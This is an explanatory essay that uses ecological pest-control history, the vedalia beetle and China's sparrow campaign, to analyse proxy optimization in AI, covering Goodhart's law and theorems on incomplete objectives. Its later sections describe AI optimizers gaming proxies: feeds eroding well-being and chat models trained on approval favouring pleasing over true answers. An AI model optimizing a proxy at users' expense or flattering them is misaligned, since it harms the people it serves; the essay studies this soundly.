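# Single-objective interventions in ecosystems and what they teach about deploying AI optimizers

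## What a single-objective intervention is

A single-objective intervention is an action on a system that someone chooses and judges by its effect on one variable. Governments, farmers and scientists have intervened in ecosystems this way for well over a century, usually to reduce the numbers of a pest by poisoning it, hunting it, or releasing an animal that eats it. Some of these projects worked very well and some did lasting damage. This history is relevant to AI because many AI systems also act to raise or lower one measured quantity, in markets and societies that react to what the systems do.

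### The scale insect and the beetle

The cottony cushion scale (*Icerya purchasi*) is a small Australian insect that sucks sap from more than 200 kinds of plant. An adult can fertilize its own eggs and carries 600 to 800 of them in a white wax sac, so one insect can start an infestation. Nursery workers in Menlo Park, California, noticed it on their acacias in 1868, according to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?*, and by 1886 it was wrecking the young citrus industry in the south of the state. Growers tried washes and cyanide fumigation, but neither worked, and many abandoned or burned their trees, according to UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale*. They had a lot to lose, because fruit going east by rail was by then worth $20 million a year, ten times as much as a decade before (Smithsonian Magazine, *The Bug That Saved California*).

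Charles Riley, who headed the entomology division of the US Department of Agriculture, suspected that the scale did no harm in Australia because something there was eating it. Congress would not pay for foreign travel, so Riley and his allies had the State Department provide $2,000 to send an entomologist to an international exposition in Melbourne. The entomologist, Albert Koebele, sailed from San Francisco in August 1888.

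Koebele was mainly looking for a parasitic fly. On October 15, in a garden in North Adelaide, he also saw a small red and black ladybird, the vedalia beetle (*Rodolia cardinalis*), eating a large scale insect. When Riley heard about the beetle, he still thought the fly was more promising. Koebele sent about 12,000 flies and, by late January 1889, only 129 live beetles. In Los Angeles, the division's field agent, D. W. Coquillett, put the beetles on an infested citrus tree enclosed in a tent. By early April they had killed nearly every scale insect on it. Coquillett then opened the tent, and by June 12 he had distributed more than 10,000 beetles to over 200 growers.

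J. R. Dobbins, one of the first growers to get beetles, had 3,200 trees in the San Gabriel Valley. Dobbins gave away more than 60,000 beetles that summer, then put up a notice on July 31 that there were none left. The beetle population had collapsed along with the scale. Riley reported that by the end of 1889 the scale was no longer a factor in Californian citrus growing. The whole project had used 514 beetles and, according to UC Riverside, cost less than $5,000. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 carloads to 2,000 within a year, though the beetle may not account for all of the increase, since the Southern Pacific railway had started running ice-cooled compartments in 1888.

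It worked mostly because of the beetle's biology. Hoddle explains in *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos* that the beetle grows from egg to adult in 18 days in warm weather and has 8 to 12 generations a year, compared with three or four for the scale. It also eats almost nothing except the scale and its close relatives. So its numbers rise fast when the scale is common and crash when the scale is rare, without anyone having to intervene.

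People probably knew little of this in 1888. According to *Biological Control, a Century of Pest Management* (Mills, 1990), specificity and quarantine became essential parts of the procedure only after those early years, so the beetle's narrow diet looks more like luck than design. By contrast, in the Galápagos Islands, which the scale reached in 1982, researchers tested the beetle on 16 other insect species in quarantine before its release in 2002. Surveys in 2009 found no attacks on other insects. The scale had fallen to harmless levels on many of the native plants it had been damaging, though less so on two of them.

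Sensible people wanted to do this again because the growers had no good alternative, the cost was trivial, and anyone could check the result by looking at a tree. The result also lasted. A hundred years later, growers needed no pesticides against the scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aussie Heroine Saved Early Orange Growers* (1989). The success led to many similar importations around the world. Koebele worked on more of them for years, first for the department and then for Hawaii, but never had another result like it.

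### Terms

An optimizer is anything that selects actions to raise or lower a chosen measure. In California, the optimizer was Riley's division, which picked the beetle for its effect on the number of living scale insects. That number was a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they want. The growers wanted healthy trees and oranges to sell, and dead scale insects were a good sign that they would get both.

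Hoddle's *Restoring Balance* defines biological control as the intentional use of one population of living things to suppress a pest, making it less abundant and less damaging than it would otherwise be. The population may be a predator, a pathogen, a competitor or a parasitoid (an insect whose young feed on a host and kill it). Classical biological control brings in the enemy from the pest's home range, as Koebele did. Ecologists call the released species the control agent.

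Eradication is a different aim. It means removing every individual of a species from an area, as when hunters shoot the last goat on an island. The vedalia beetle did not eradicate the scale in California. The control persists because a few scales survive there and feed a few beetles.

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to intervention. In a citrus orchard, for example, beetles eat scale insects and reduce their numbers, ants come for the sugary waste the scales excrete, and growers spray or stop spraying depending on what they see.

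### What counts as a backfire

An intervention backfires if its outcome is worse than what would have happened without it, judged by everything the intervener cares about, not just the intervention's objective. In symbols, it backfires if V(a) < V(0), where V(a) is the value of the outcome with the intervention and V(0) is the value of the outcome without it.

The planners of an intervention care about more than its target, so an intervention can hit its target and still backfire. China's campaign against sparrows killed sparrows as planned, but the planners wanted grain, and sparrows also ate insects that damage crops. An intervention can also miss its target and still do damage, as the introduction of cane toads to Australia did.

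The comparison is with V(0), which is often much worse than the situation at the time of the decision. In 2005 an invasive gall wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the wiliwili, a tree of the islands' endangered dry forests. People started banking seed in case the species died out. In 2008 the state's agriculture department released an African wasp whose young eat the gall wasp's larvae, and this worked. Mark Wright, an insect ecologist at the University of Hawaii, told Undark that without it the trees might be extinct by now. If the African wasp had done some harm to native insects, the fair comparison would still have been with a Hawaii that had lost its wiliwili.

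People confuse two other outcomes with backfires. One is a miss, where the pest persists, nothing else suffers, and the intervener loses only the cost of trying. Koebele's flies came close to this in Los Angeles, where Coquillett put all 12,000 under one tree and very few were left by April. The same species did establish itself in California, probably from an earlier release near San Francisco, and later became the scale's main natural enemy along the coast. Misses are common. Only about 10% of programs against insects and their relatives have fully controlled the pest, according to Hoddle's *Restoring Balance*. Misses also cost little compared with what successes return. Ten Australian-sponsored projects together returned about 13 times their cost, although only four had documented success.

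The other is a hit with side effects smaller than the benefit. The emerald ash borer, an invasive beetle, threatens roughly 8 billion ash trees in North America, and the insects that researchers release against it may also affect some native insects. Daniel Gruner, an entomologist who works on the problem, thinks most people would accept that in exchange for keeping the ash. But people weigh such effects differently, so calling an intervention a backfire requires specifying whose aims it is judged against. A control agent that helps farmers and harms a native moth, for example, may be a net gain on a farmer's V and a net loss on a conservationist's.

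### Goodhart's law

Most of the trouble with single objectives comes from the gap between the proxy and the goal. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes." People now apply the name Goodhart's law to almost any case where pursuing a measure makes it unreliable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the name covers.

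In this setup, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and keeps only the states of the world in which M is above some threshold. The variants differ in why a high M then stops indicating a high G.

*Regressional.* The proxy is the goal plus noise, M = G + e, so selecting for high M also selects for lucky noise. If G and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected goal at a given score m is

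E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)).

When true performance and measurement error vary equally, on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is luck. An agency that tests twenty candidate predators in cages and releases the top scorer should expect it to do less well in the field than it did in the cage. Any inexact measure has this regressional effect, but the effect alone usually leads to disappointing results rather than harm.

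In the *extremal* case, the proxy tracked the goal over the range where people observed it, but selection pushes the system out of that range. An agency that picks predators by how many pests they kill in an outbreak can end up with species that are bad at finding the few survivors once the pest is rare. Mills gives a similar explanation for many failed importations.

In the causal case, the regulator's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. A low count of scale insects in an orchard normally predicts a low count next month, because vedalia beetles eat the survivors. *Cottony cushion scale, vedalia and DDT in central California* (DeBach, 1947) describes how growers who used DDT to lower the count in the 1940s also killed the beetles, and the scale broke out again. Growers repeated the mistake with newer insecticides in the 1950s, in the 1970s and around 2000.

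In the *adversarial* case, someone else with different goals responds to the measure. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people collected by breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as only supposedly historical, so it is safest to take it as an illustration.

The vedalia project also relied on a proxy, the number of living scale insects on a tree. This caused no trouble because the proxy closely matched the problem that was ruining the growers, and because the pressure stopped by itself when the insects ran out. Neither condition holds in general. The size of a Goodhart effect depends on how strongly the optimizer optimizes its proxy, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI as the field where the effect matters most.

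### Who is optimizing

In the ecological cases the optimizer is an institution. Riley's division chose to lower the scale count in California and did it by using the way the beetle ate, bred and starved, though the beetle itself had no such goal. When released animals did damage, the mistake was made by the department or the growers' association that picked them.

AI cases usually involve two optimizers, a company and the AI system it uses. The company chooses a measure, such as time spent in an app, and then trains or instructs the system to select actions that raise it. Unlike a beetle introduced into an ecosystem, which cannot look for new ways to improve a government's statistics, the AI system can find ways to raise its measure that nobody at the company thought of.

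Such systems now work on social and economic measures in at least four places.

Feed ranking reaches the most people. For each post, a model predicts how likely a given user is to click, comment or keep watching, and the app orders the feed by a weighted sum of those predictions. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use largely for private messages, so the audience for ranked feeds is smaller. Meta's revenue for the quarter was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier (Meta, 2026). In August the company had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The settlement does not establish what caused the harm, but click counts plainly don't measure teenagers' mental health.

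Airlines, ride-hailing companies and large landlords use software that estimates how demand responds to price and adjusts the price to raise revenue. Buyers and competitors respond, often with software of their own, so each system bases its estimates on a market that its own prices are changing.

For chat models trained on user approval, the measure is people's ratings. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the chat model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The developer and the user want answers that are true and useful, but this training rewards answers that people like.

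Personal AI agents, the newest of the four, act through a person's accounts as well as answering in text. Meta launched one called Muse in August 2026, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had signed up, though that figure doesn't measure regular use. OpenAI followed in September with Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working toward the user's goals after the user closes the chat, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Dots required a $100 plan until December 2, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. With the right permissions, a Dot can send email and buy things, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI tracks how well its agents do such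 work with LifeVal, an evaluation made up of chores like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A completed booking is also a proxy for what the person wants, since they may have wanted a different class or preferred to keep the money.

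## Killing a pest that also did useful work: China's sparrow campaign

Some pests are also useful. If people consider only the harm a pest does, they can lose more by killing it than they save. An omitted function is a benefit, like the pest's useful work, that the target provides but the intervener's objective leaves out.

China's campaign against sparrows (1955–60) is the best-known case. Sparrows eat grain, but they feed their young largely on insects, including crop pests. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that killing the sparrows led to nearly two million deaths in the famine of 1959–61.

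Suppose a sparrow eats g kilograms of grain a year and saves s kilograms by eating insects. Killing n sparrows then changes the harvest by n × (g − s) kilograms. The planners in effect set s to zero, so every dead sparrow looked like a gain. The next section explains a theorem about AI systems with incomplete objectives, which starts from the same kind of omission.

It is also a mistake to treat s as a fixed number, because insects breed. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the Lotka–Volterra model, a pest population x grows at a rate r when nothing eats it, and y predators remove it at a rate by:

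dx/dt = x × (r − by).

The pest population holds steady when predation (by) equals the pest's growth rate without predators (r). If people kill a share k of the predators and keep their numbers down, the pest's growth rate rises from zero to kr. If a pest would multiply tenfold over a season without predators, killing 20% of its predators leaves about 58% more pests at the end of the season than killing none, and killing half leaves about three times as many. Real insects run out of food and have other enemies, so these figures only illustrate how a modest loss of predators can lead to a large increase in pests.

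### From the farmers' complaints to the reversal

Sparrows were a late addition to China's list of pests. A 1952 health campaign had targeted flies, rats, fleas, lice and mosquitoes because they spread disease, according to *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動* (耿, 2023), a history of sparrow killing around the world. Then farmers complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. In November 1955 Mao and the provincial party secretaries agreed on a 17-point farm plan, which set steep targets for grain yields and called for the near-elimination of rats, sparrows, flies and mosquitoes within seven years. The plan included a note that the case for eliminating crows still needed study, but no such caveat for sparrows.

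Complaints about sparrows had some basis. In 1954, officials promoting a second rice crop around Changsha reported that sparrows had damaged 35% of the ears in the early crop. The *People's Daily* wrote in 1956 that one sparrow ate about three *sheng* (three litres) of grain a year. Geng suspects that many local reports were exaggerated, because double-cropping had other problems, such as seedlings rotting in the cold, and sparrows were easy to blame.

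Cheng Tso-hsin, a leading ornithologist, wrote in the *People's Daily* in January 1956 that over a whole year sparrows did far more harm than good, and explained how to kill them. Later that year, after zoologists had argued about the birds at a meeting in Qingdao, Cheng and colleagues collected 848 sparrows from orchards and farmland and measured their stomach contents. *История печально знаменитой компании по уничтожению воробьёв в Китае* (Шергалин, 2015) reprints an account of the results from Cheng's biography. The sparrows ate mostly grass seed in winter and many insects in spring, and they damaged ripe crops in July and August. Insects made up as much as 95% of the nestlings' diet, though Frank and colleagues cite a later study that puts the share for young birds at 70–80%. Cheng now recommended controlling sparrows at harvest time and around granaries, and otherwise leaving them alone.

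The best-known objector was Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His main precedent was Frederick the Great, who supposedly tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, got an outbreak of insects, and had to import more sparrows. Part of this is plausible, because German authorities did require each citizen to hand over a yearly quota of sparrow heads. But Geng describes sparrows as a serious problem in Germany until 1816, and people there kept killing them afterwards, which fits poorly with Frederick having had to import them.

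Zhu also pointed to cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to eat insects. But by 1889 the US Department of Agriculture was recommending that Americans exterminate their imported sparrows, which ate grain and drove out native birds that were better at controlling insects. So Zhu's evidence didn't show that China's sparrows were worth keeping, though it easily justified the further research Zhu wanted before anyone decided.

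The critics won a concession in 1957, when a revised farm plan exempted sparrows in cities and wooded areas, but the mass campaign of 1958 went ahead in the cities anyway. Mao pressed for it repeatedly between March and May, and in a speech on May 18 he called for everyone to join in, including five-year-olds. Local governments concentrated on sparrows partly because they were the easiest of the four pests to kill. People tore down nests, smashed eggs, and banged pots and gongs to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Everyone had to start at the same moment, or the birds would fly somewhere quieter. Shanghai reported destroying 251,624 sparrows and eggs after an assault that began at 5 a.m. on April 27. In Beijing, more than 2,000 scientists and staff of the Academy took part, and Cheng was among those directing them.

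The usual figure for the whole campaign is two billion dead sparrows. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), based on an interview with Shaoda Wang, one of the study's authors, reports that this figure comes from central government records and that researchers view it with considerable scepticism because local officials had political reasons to report big numbers.

In 1959 people reported serious insect outbreaks in the countryside, and insects stripped the leaves from trees in many large cities. On November 27 the Academy sent Mao a report on sparrows. Frank and colleagues present it as part of a wave of strong opposition from scientists, but in Geng's summary it is cautious. It said that scientists in China and abroad did not fully agree about sparrows, that the birds' harm and benefit depended on place and season, and that some scientists would rather aim to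 eliminate sparrow damage than sparrows. It added that many biologists thought the 1957 revision was about right but that some cities hadn't followed it.

Mao had the report circulated two days later. The Academy held two meetings on the question that winter and set up a research group. In March 1960 Mao ordered people to stop killing sparrows and to kill bedbugs instead, and the national legislature wrote the change into the farm plan on April 10.

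Many retellings add that China then imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Frank and colleagues repeat this, citing a book chapter by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and a piece on a local news site, but say in a footnote that they could not find formal validation. Even if it happened, the imports would have replaced only one in 8,000 of the birds in the official kill count, so most of the recovery must have come from surviving sparrows breeding.

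### Estimating the damage

Nobody counted sparrows in China in the 1950s, so Frank and colleagues use habitat as a stand-in for sparrow numbers. They take recent sightings from eBird, a database of birdwatchers' records, and look up the temperature, rainfall, elevation and soil at each location. BIOCLIM, a standard ecological model, then scores every Chinese county by how closely it resembles those locations. A county with a high score probably had more sparrows in 1957, and so could lose more of them.

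Harvest figures were also a problem, because local officials had inflated their reports to Beijing. The study instead uses county gazetteers, local histories that committees compiled in the 1990s, when there was little to gain from exaggerating the 1959 harvest. The sample has 421 counties that grew rice and 495 that grew wheat, and many grew both.

The method is a difference-in-differences comparison, which asks whether the gap between sparrow-rich and sparrow-poor counties changed after the killing began. For county c in year t, the study estimates

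Y(c,t) = β(t) × S(c) + county effect + year effect + error,

where Y is the outcome, such as tonnes of rice, and S is the sparrow score. The county effect absorbs lasting differences such as soil, and the year effect absorbs anything that hit the whole country equally. The coefficient β(t) then gives the extra change since 1957 that goes with a higher score. If sparrows protected crops, it should be near zero before 1958 and negative afterwards.

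The study finds roughly this pattern. Rice and wheat output in the sparrow-rich counties showed no downward trend before 1958. Afterwards it fell further than elsewhere, then returned to its earlier level around 1964 or 1965. The single-year estimates are imprecise, and several are not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the main crop figures pool 1958 to 1961.

| Outcome | Score higher by one standard deviation | Above-median vs. below-median score |
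| --- | --- | --- |
| Rice output per county, 1958–61 | −3,129 tonnes (−5.3%) | −8,130 tonnes (−13.7%) |
| Wheat output per county, 1958–61 | −1,145 tonnes (−8.7%) | −1,460 tonnes (−11.0%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 people, 1960 | +3.3 (+9.6%) | +13.1 (+38.9%) |

The percentages in the middle column are the difference between two counties whose scores are one standard deviation apart. People often misquote them as the total effect of killing the sparrows.

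The death figures are less certain than the crop figures. The 9.6% applies only to 1960, the worst year of the famine. For 1958 to 1961 combined, the study finds a statistically significant increase of about 5 deaths per 1,000 people a year when it compares counties above and below the median, but no significant effect when it uses the continuous score.

To get national totals, the study multiplies each county's score by the estimated effect for 1959, 1960 and 1961 and adds up the results. This gives about 27 million tonnes of lost rice and wheat, or 19.6% of the output China lost during the famine. The same method gives 1,954,169 deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's total. These totals assume that the damage rises linearly with the score and that a county with a score of zero lost nothing, which comparing counties can't test. Insects that bred in one county and flew to the next would make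 the true loss larger than the estimate.

By the campaign's own arithmetic, if two billion sparrows each ate three litres of grain a year, killing them would have saved roughly 4 million tonnes a year. The study's estimate works out to a loss of about 9 million tonnes a year. That loss is net of any savings, since the harvest already includes the grain the dead sparrows would have eaten.

### Could something else explain it?

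Sparrow-rich counties might have suffered more for some unrelated reason. The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialize and collectivize the country at high speed, and zealous local officials might have pushed all of its policies harder. The study therefore uses habitat scores instead of reported kills, which would partly measure zeal. It also controls for provincial differences in communal dining, steel production, cattle slaughter and persecution of "rightists". Including all the controls leaves only a little over half of the sample, but the effects remain.

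Sweet potatoes help test whether insects caused the crop losses, because they grow underground, where locusts and planthoppers do less damage. A drought or a shortage of farm workers should have cut sweet potato output along with rice and wheat, but a plague of insects should have spared it. In the sparrow-rich counties, sweet potato output rose by 1,263 tonnes per standard deviation in 1958–61 and by 2,732 tonnes in 1962–65.

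This is decent evidence against drought, but weaker than it looks. Only 206 counties had data, and the increase for 1958–61 disappears when the study controls for population. Also, from 1960 the government let farmers grow sweet potatoes on private plots, exempt from state collection. Hungry counties would have planted more of them whatever had ruined their grain.

The results change little when the study controls for how well each crop suits each county, drops outliers, keeps only counties with complete records, or allows neighbouring counties to share the same shocks. The estimated crop losses also fall well within the range produced by 2,000 simulations of the Lotka–Volterra model in which predators were cut by 1% to 20%. This shows only that the losses are plausible, since the simulated damage depends heavily on the parameters chosen, as the authors acknowledge.

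A bigger worry is that the score may measure the wrong bird. To validate it, the study applied the same model to the United States, where trained observers do count birds, and counties with higher scores had more of them. Chinese provinces with higher scores also reported killing more sparrows per square kilometre, though the correlation is noisy. But the paper calls the house sparrow the dominant species in China, while the bird in Cheng's 1957 diet study was the tree sparrow, *Passer montanus*. The two species live in broadly similar places, but if the score comes from house sparrow sightings, it is a rougher guide to where the sparrows killed in the campaign lived.

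The study's biggest gap is that no one recorded insect pest outbreaks county by county. It compares sparrow habitat with harvests, so the role of insects is inferred. It also can't fully separate the effect of killing sparrows from that of killing the rats, flies and mosquitoes the campaign also targeted, because they thrive in much the same places. Killing rats, though, should have raised harvests, if anything. The noise and traps probably killed other insect-eating birds too, so part of the estimated harvest loss is probably due to their deaths.

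In a passage that Shergalin quotes, the historian Judith Shapiro judged it impossible to calculate how much grain insects destroyed after the sparrows were killed, because so many other things affected the harvest. Frank and colleagues have since made a serious attempt. The direction of the effect on crops looks fairly solid, but their estimate of the national death toll is rough and could be far off.

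### How grain quotas multiplied the loss

In China, the state took a share of each county's grain to feed the cities, to redistribute and to export. How much people could eat depended on both the harvest and the state's share, so a smaller harvest didn't have to cause a famine.

The state took more grain from the sparrow-rich counties even though their crops had failed. It also took a larger share of their harvest, and that share rose most, relative to other counties, in 1960. Frank and colleagues think the likely reason is that the government expected harvests to improve where the sparrows were gone. Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin said in 1960 that "sparrows have mostly been eradicated, crop yield has been growing steadily". Inflated reports from local officials supported this belief, and the government kept exporting food while people starved, according to VoxDev.

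The government killed the sparrows because it failed to account for the insects they ate, and the same omission then probably led it to overestimate how much grain it could safely take.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much the quotas mattered. On average, the state took about 22% of the harvest in the sparrow-rich counties before the campaign and 29% during it. If a county's harvest falls by 9% and the state's share stays at 22%, people have 9% less grain. If the share also rises to 29%, they have 17% less. (The share rose by nearly as much in the sparrow-poor counties when averaged over 1958–61, so much of this extra burden was national.)

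The timing of the deaths also points to the quotas. Sparrow-rich counties lost the most rice in 1960 and 1961, and the most wheat in 1961. Most of the extra deaths came in 1960, when the state's share peaked. In 1961 the government cut its collections and began sending grain to the countryside, and deaths fell even though harvests were still poor. Frank and colleagues conclude that killing the sparrows would probably not have caused all of these deaths without the quota system.

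### The other causes of the famine

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Even if the study is exactly right, about 80% of the lost output and more than 90% of the deaths had causes other than the killing of sparrows.

Economists have found several other reasons for the fall in production. Once farmers could no longer leave the collective farms, those who worked hard could not avoid supporting those who didn't, and effort collapsed. Peasants slaughtered their draft animals for meat before the collectives could take them, leaving fewer to plough. The push to make steel drew attention and labour away from the 1958 harvest. Later research found no sudden abnormal change in the weather, although the government had blamed natural disasters.

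Lower grain production alone doesn't explain how many people died. Most recent work puts much of the blame on distribution: the state took too much grain, adjusted its quotas too slowly and kept exporting, while local officials had career reasons to look radical.

The sparrow campaign still counts as a backfire by a wide margin. The government targeted flies, mosquitoes and rats to improve public health, but it killed sparrows only to get more grain. Any net loss of grain would have made the killing worse than doing nothing, so this verdict doesn't depend on the figure of two million deaths.

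## Objectives that leave things out: the theorem and the evidence from feeds and chatbots

China's planners counted the grain that sparrows ate but not the insects. AI developers face a similar problem whenever they care about many things but can measure only a few. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective for long enough leaves people worse off than before, with no limit on how much worse.

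Real systems only partly meet the theorem's demanding conditions. Studies of social media feeds and chatbots find that some things outside the objective get worse, but most of the measured effects are modest, and some careful experiments have found none.

### The model

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Utility U(s) measures how good the state is for people and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Once resources run out, an optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute k has a floor b(k), the lowest value it can take.

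People can't write down everything in U, so they give the optimizer a proxy that covers only J of its L attributes, with J < L. The optimizer then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. The proxy doesn't depend on the other attributes, so the optimizer isn't rewarded for protecting them or penalized for lowering them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. So the designers put revenue and quality in the proxy and leave out the other two.

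Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the optimizer treats the two attributes in each pair alike, the feed goes through these states:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
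| Early gains | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades are very good. Lowering diversity and well-being from 7 to 6 frees enough resources to raise revenue and quality from 1 to 3.7. The last trades are terrible, because lowering diversity and well-being from 1 to 0 raises revenue and quality by only 0.07 each. The optimizer makes both kinds of trade because both raise the proxy.

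Someone watching only the proxy would see it improve throughout. Utility starts to fall when the proxy is at 10, but it doesn't drop below its starting level until the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum. In this example, at least, an optimizer that stopped a little short of the maximum would have produced a net gain in utility.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers the end state. Take any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers. If optimization settles at a state s*, then

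s*(k) = b(k) for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

Everything outside the objective ends up at its floor. As long as well-being is above its floor, the optimizer can lower well-being slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the feed can't have settled yet.

This alone doesn't prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an end state might be the best available if the omitted attributes matter little enough.

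Theorem 2 deals with harm. Call optimization *u-costly* if utility is at or below u in the limit, as the proxy approaches its maximum. Then

the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u

if and only if, for every u, every such proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k outside the proxy, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever b(k) < B.

A compact set includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. The condition therefore means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. (The floors don't count in this test.) When the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy lowers utility to any given level or below it.

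The proof extends the same swapping argument. A possible state is tolerable if its utility is at least some chosen level u. The tolerable states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, we can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any tolerable state, so it must be intolerable. An optimizer that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the highest tolerable score, and every state above that score is intolerable. The omitted attribute's floor must be low enough to allow the swap.

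Conversely, if the set isn't compact, the world can move in some direction forever while utility stays at or above u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to build a proxy and an optimization path along which utility keeps returning to at least u.

When the condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Roughly, it holds if the value of each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero. That is plausible for most things people want. The result also doesn't depend on the optimizer's method, or on which attributes the designers choose, as long as they leave something out.

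### When an incomplete proxy does no harm

The most useful criticism, from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, is that Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in a given case its floor may be too high. Neth's example has two goods, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that covers only happiness. Optimizing the proxy reduces beauty to zero and leaves utility at about 4.25. People end up worse off if both goods started at 3, with utility 6, but better off if both started at 2, with utility 4, even though they lose all beauty in either case.

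The same goes for the feed. A badly run feed that starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), with utility 12, also ends at 14.1, so its users are better off even though they lose all diversity and well-being. Whether an incomplete objective backfires therefore depends partly on how good things were before optimization began.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some number u, then every feasible state has utility of at least u, and the set of these states is unbounded, so it is not compact. Yet proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

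Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Harm then follows directly from Theorem 1, because optimization ends with the attribute at its floor. People only need to rank states as better or worse, without putting numbers on them. Before they start, planners can ask whether there is anything outside the objective whose complete loss no gain could make up for.

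The Actual Balance condition is stricter than it needs to be, though. In the feed that starts at a utility of 16, the best possible state with zero well-being has a utility of 17.3, with the other three attributes at 5.8 each. The same is true for zero diversity, so the condition fails. But optimization still ends at 14.1, below the starting utility. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the present.

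Another objection is that the model lets the optimizer adjust each attribute separately, limited only by resources. Real optimizers choose actions, and one action usually changes many attributes at once. Many things people value also tend to rise and fall together, at least across the states that are easy to reach. For example, it is hard to make a restaurant popular without making the food decent. The more attributes an objective covers, the harder it is to raise them all while ruining the rest.

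This is probably why so many crude objectives work. In 1889 the easy way to reduce the number of scale insects in California also saved the orange trees. Burning every orange tree would have reduced the number too, but the growers wanted to save their trees.

The objection gets weaker as optimizers become more capable, because a capable optimizer can find actions that break the correlation between the proxy and everything else. At any level of capability, an imperfect objective may be good enough if its error is small, but the acceptable margin of error shrinks as capability grows. Developers are also getting better at teaching systems what people want, so the outcome depends on whether this teaching improves faster than capability. Nobody knows how wide the margin is, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization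 will turn harmful.

### Objectives that mention everything

Including every attribute people care about may not prevent the failures the theorems describe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, found that such objectives can also fail badly if they trade the attributes off at different rates than people do.

The theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible states are bounded, some objective that rises with every attribute will push utility down to a level η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier has utility of η or lower.

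They illustrate it with an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. The agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. It can buy good ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. Every point along that trade-off, including the one where the agent gives up customer satisfaction entirely, is the best outcome under some objective that gives weight to both.

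In the feed example, the worst states on the frontier are those like (10, 0, 0, 0), with utility 10. So an objective that covers all four attributes could still lower the feed's utility from 16 to 10.

It would have to get the trade-offs very wrong, however. Suppose the objective is a weighted sum that counts revenue and quality w times as heavily as diversity and well-being, when people value all four equally. Optimization then ends with revenue and quality w times as high as the other two. If w is 2, utility ends at 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. If w is 7, it ends at 16, no better than the start, and if w is 10, it ends at 15.5. The designers can therefore overweight revenue and quality by a factor of almost seven and still raise utility. That factor depends on the starting point and the constraint, but in this case giving something a crude weight is much safer than leaving it out.

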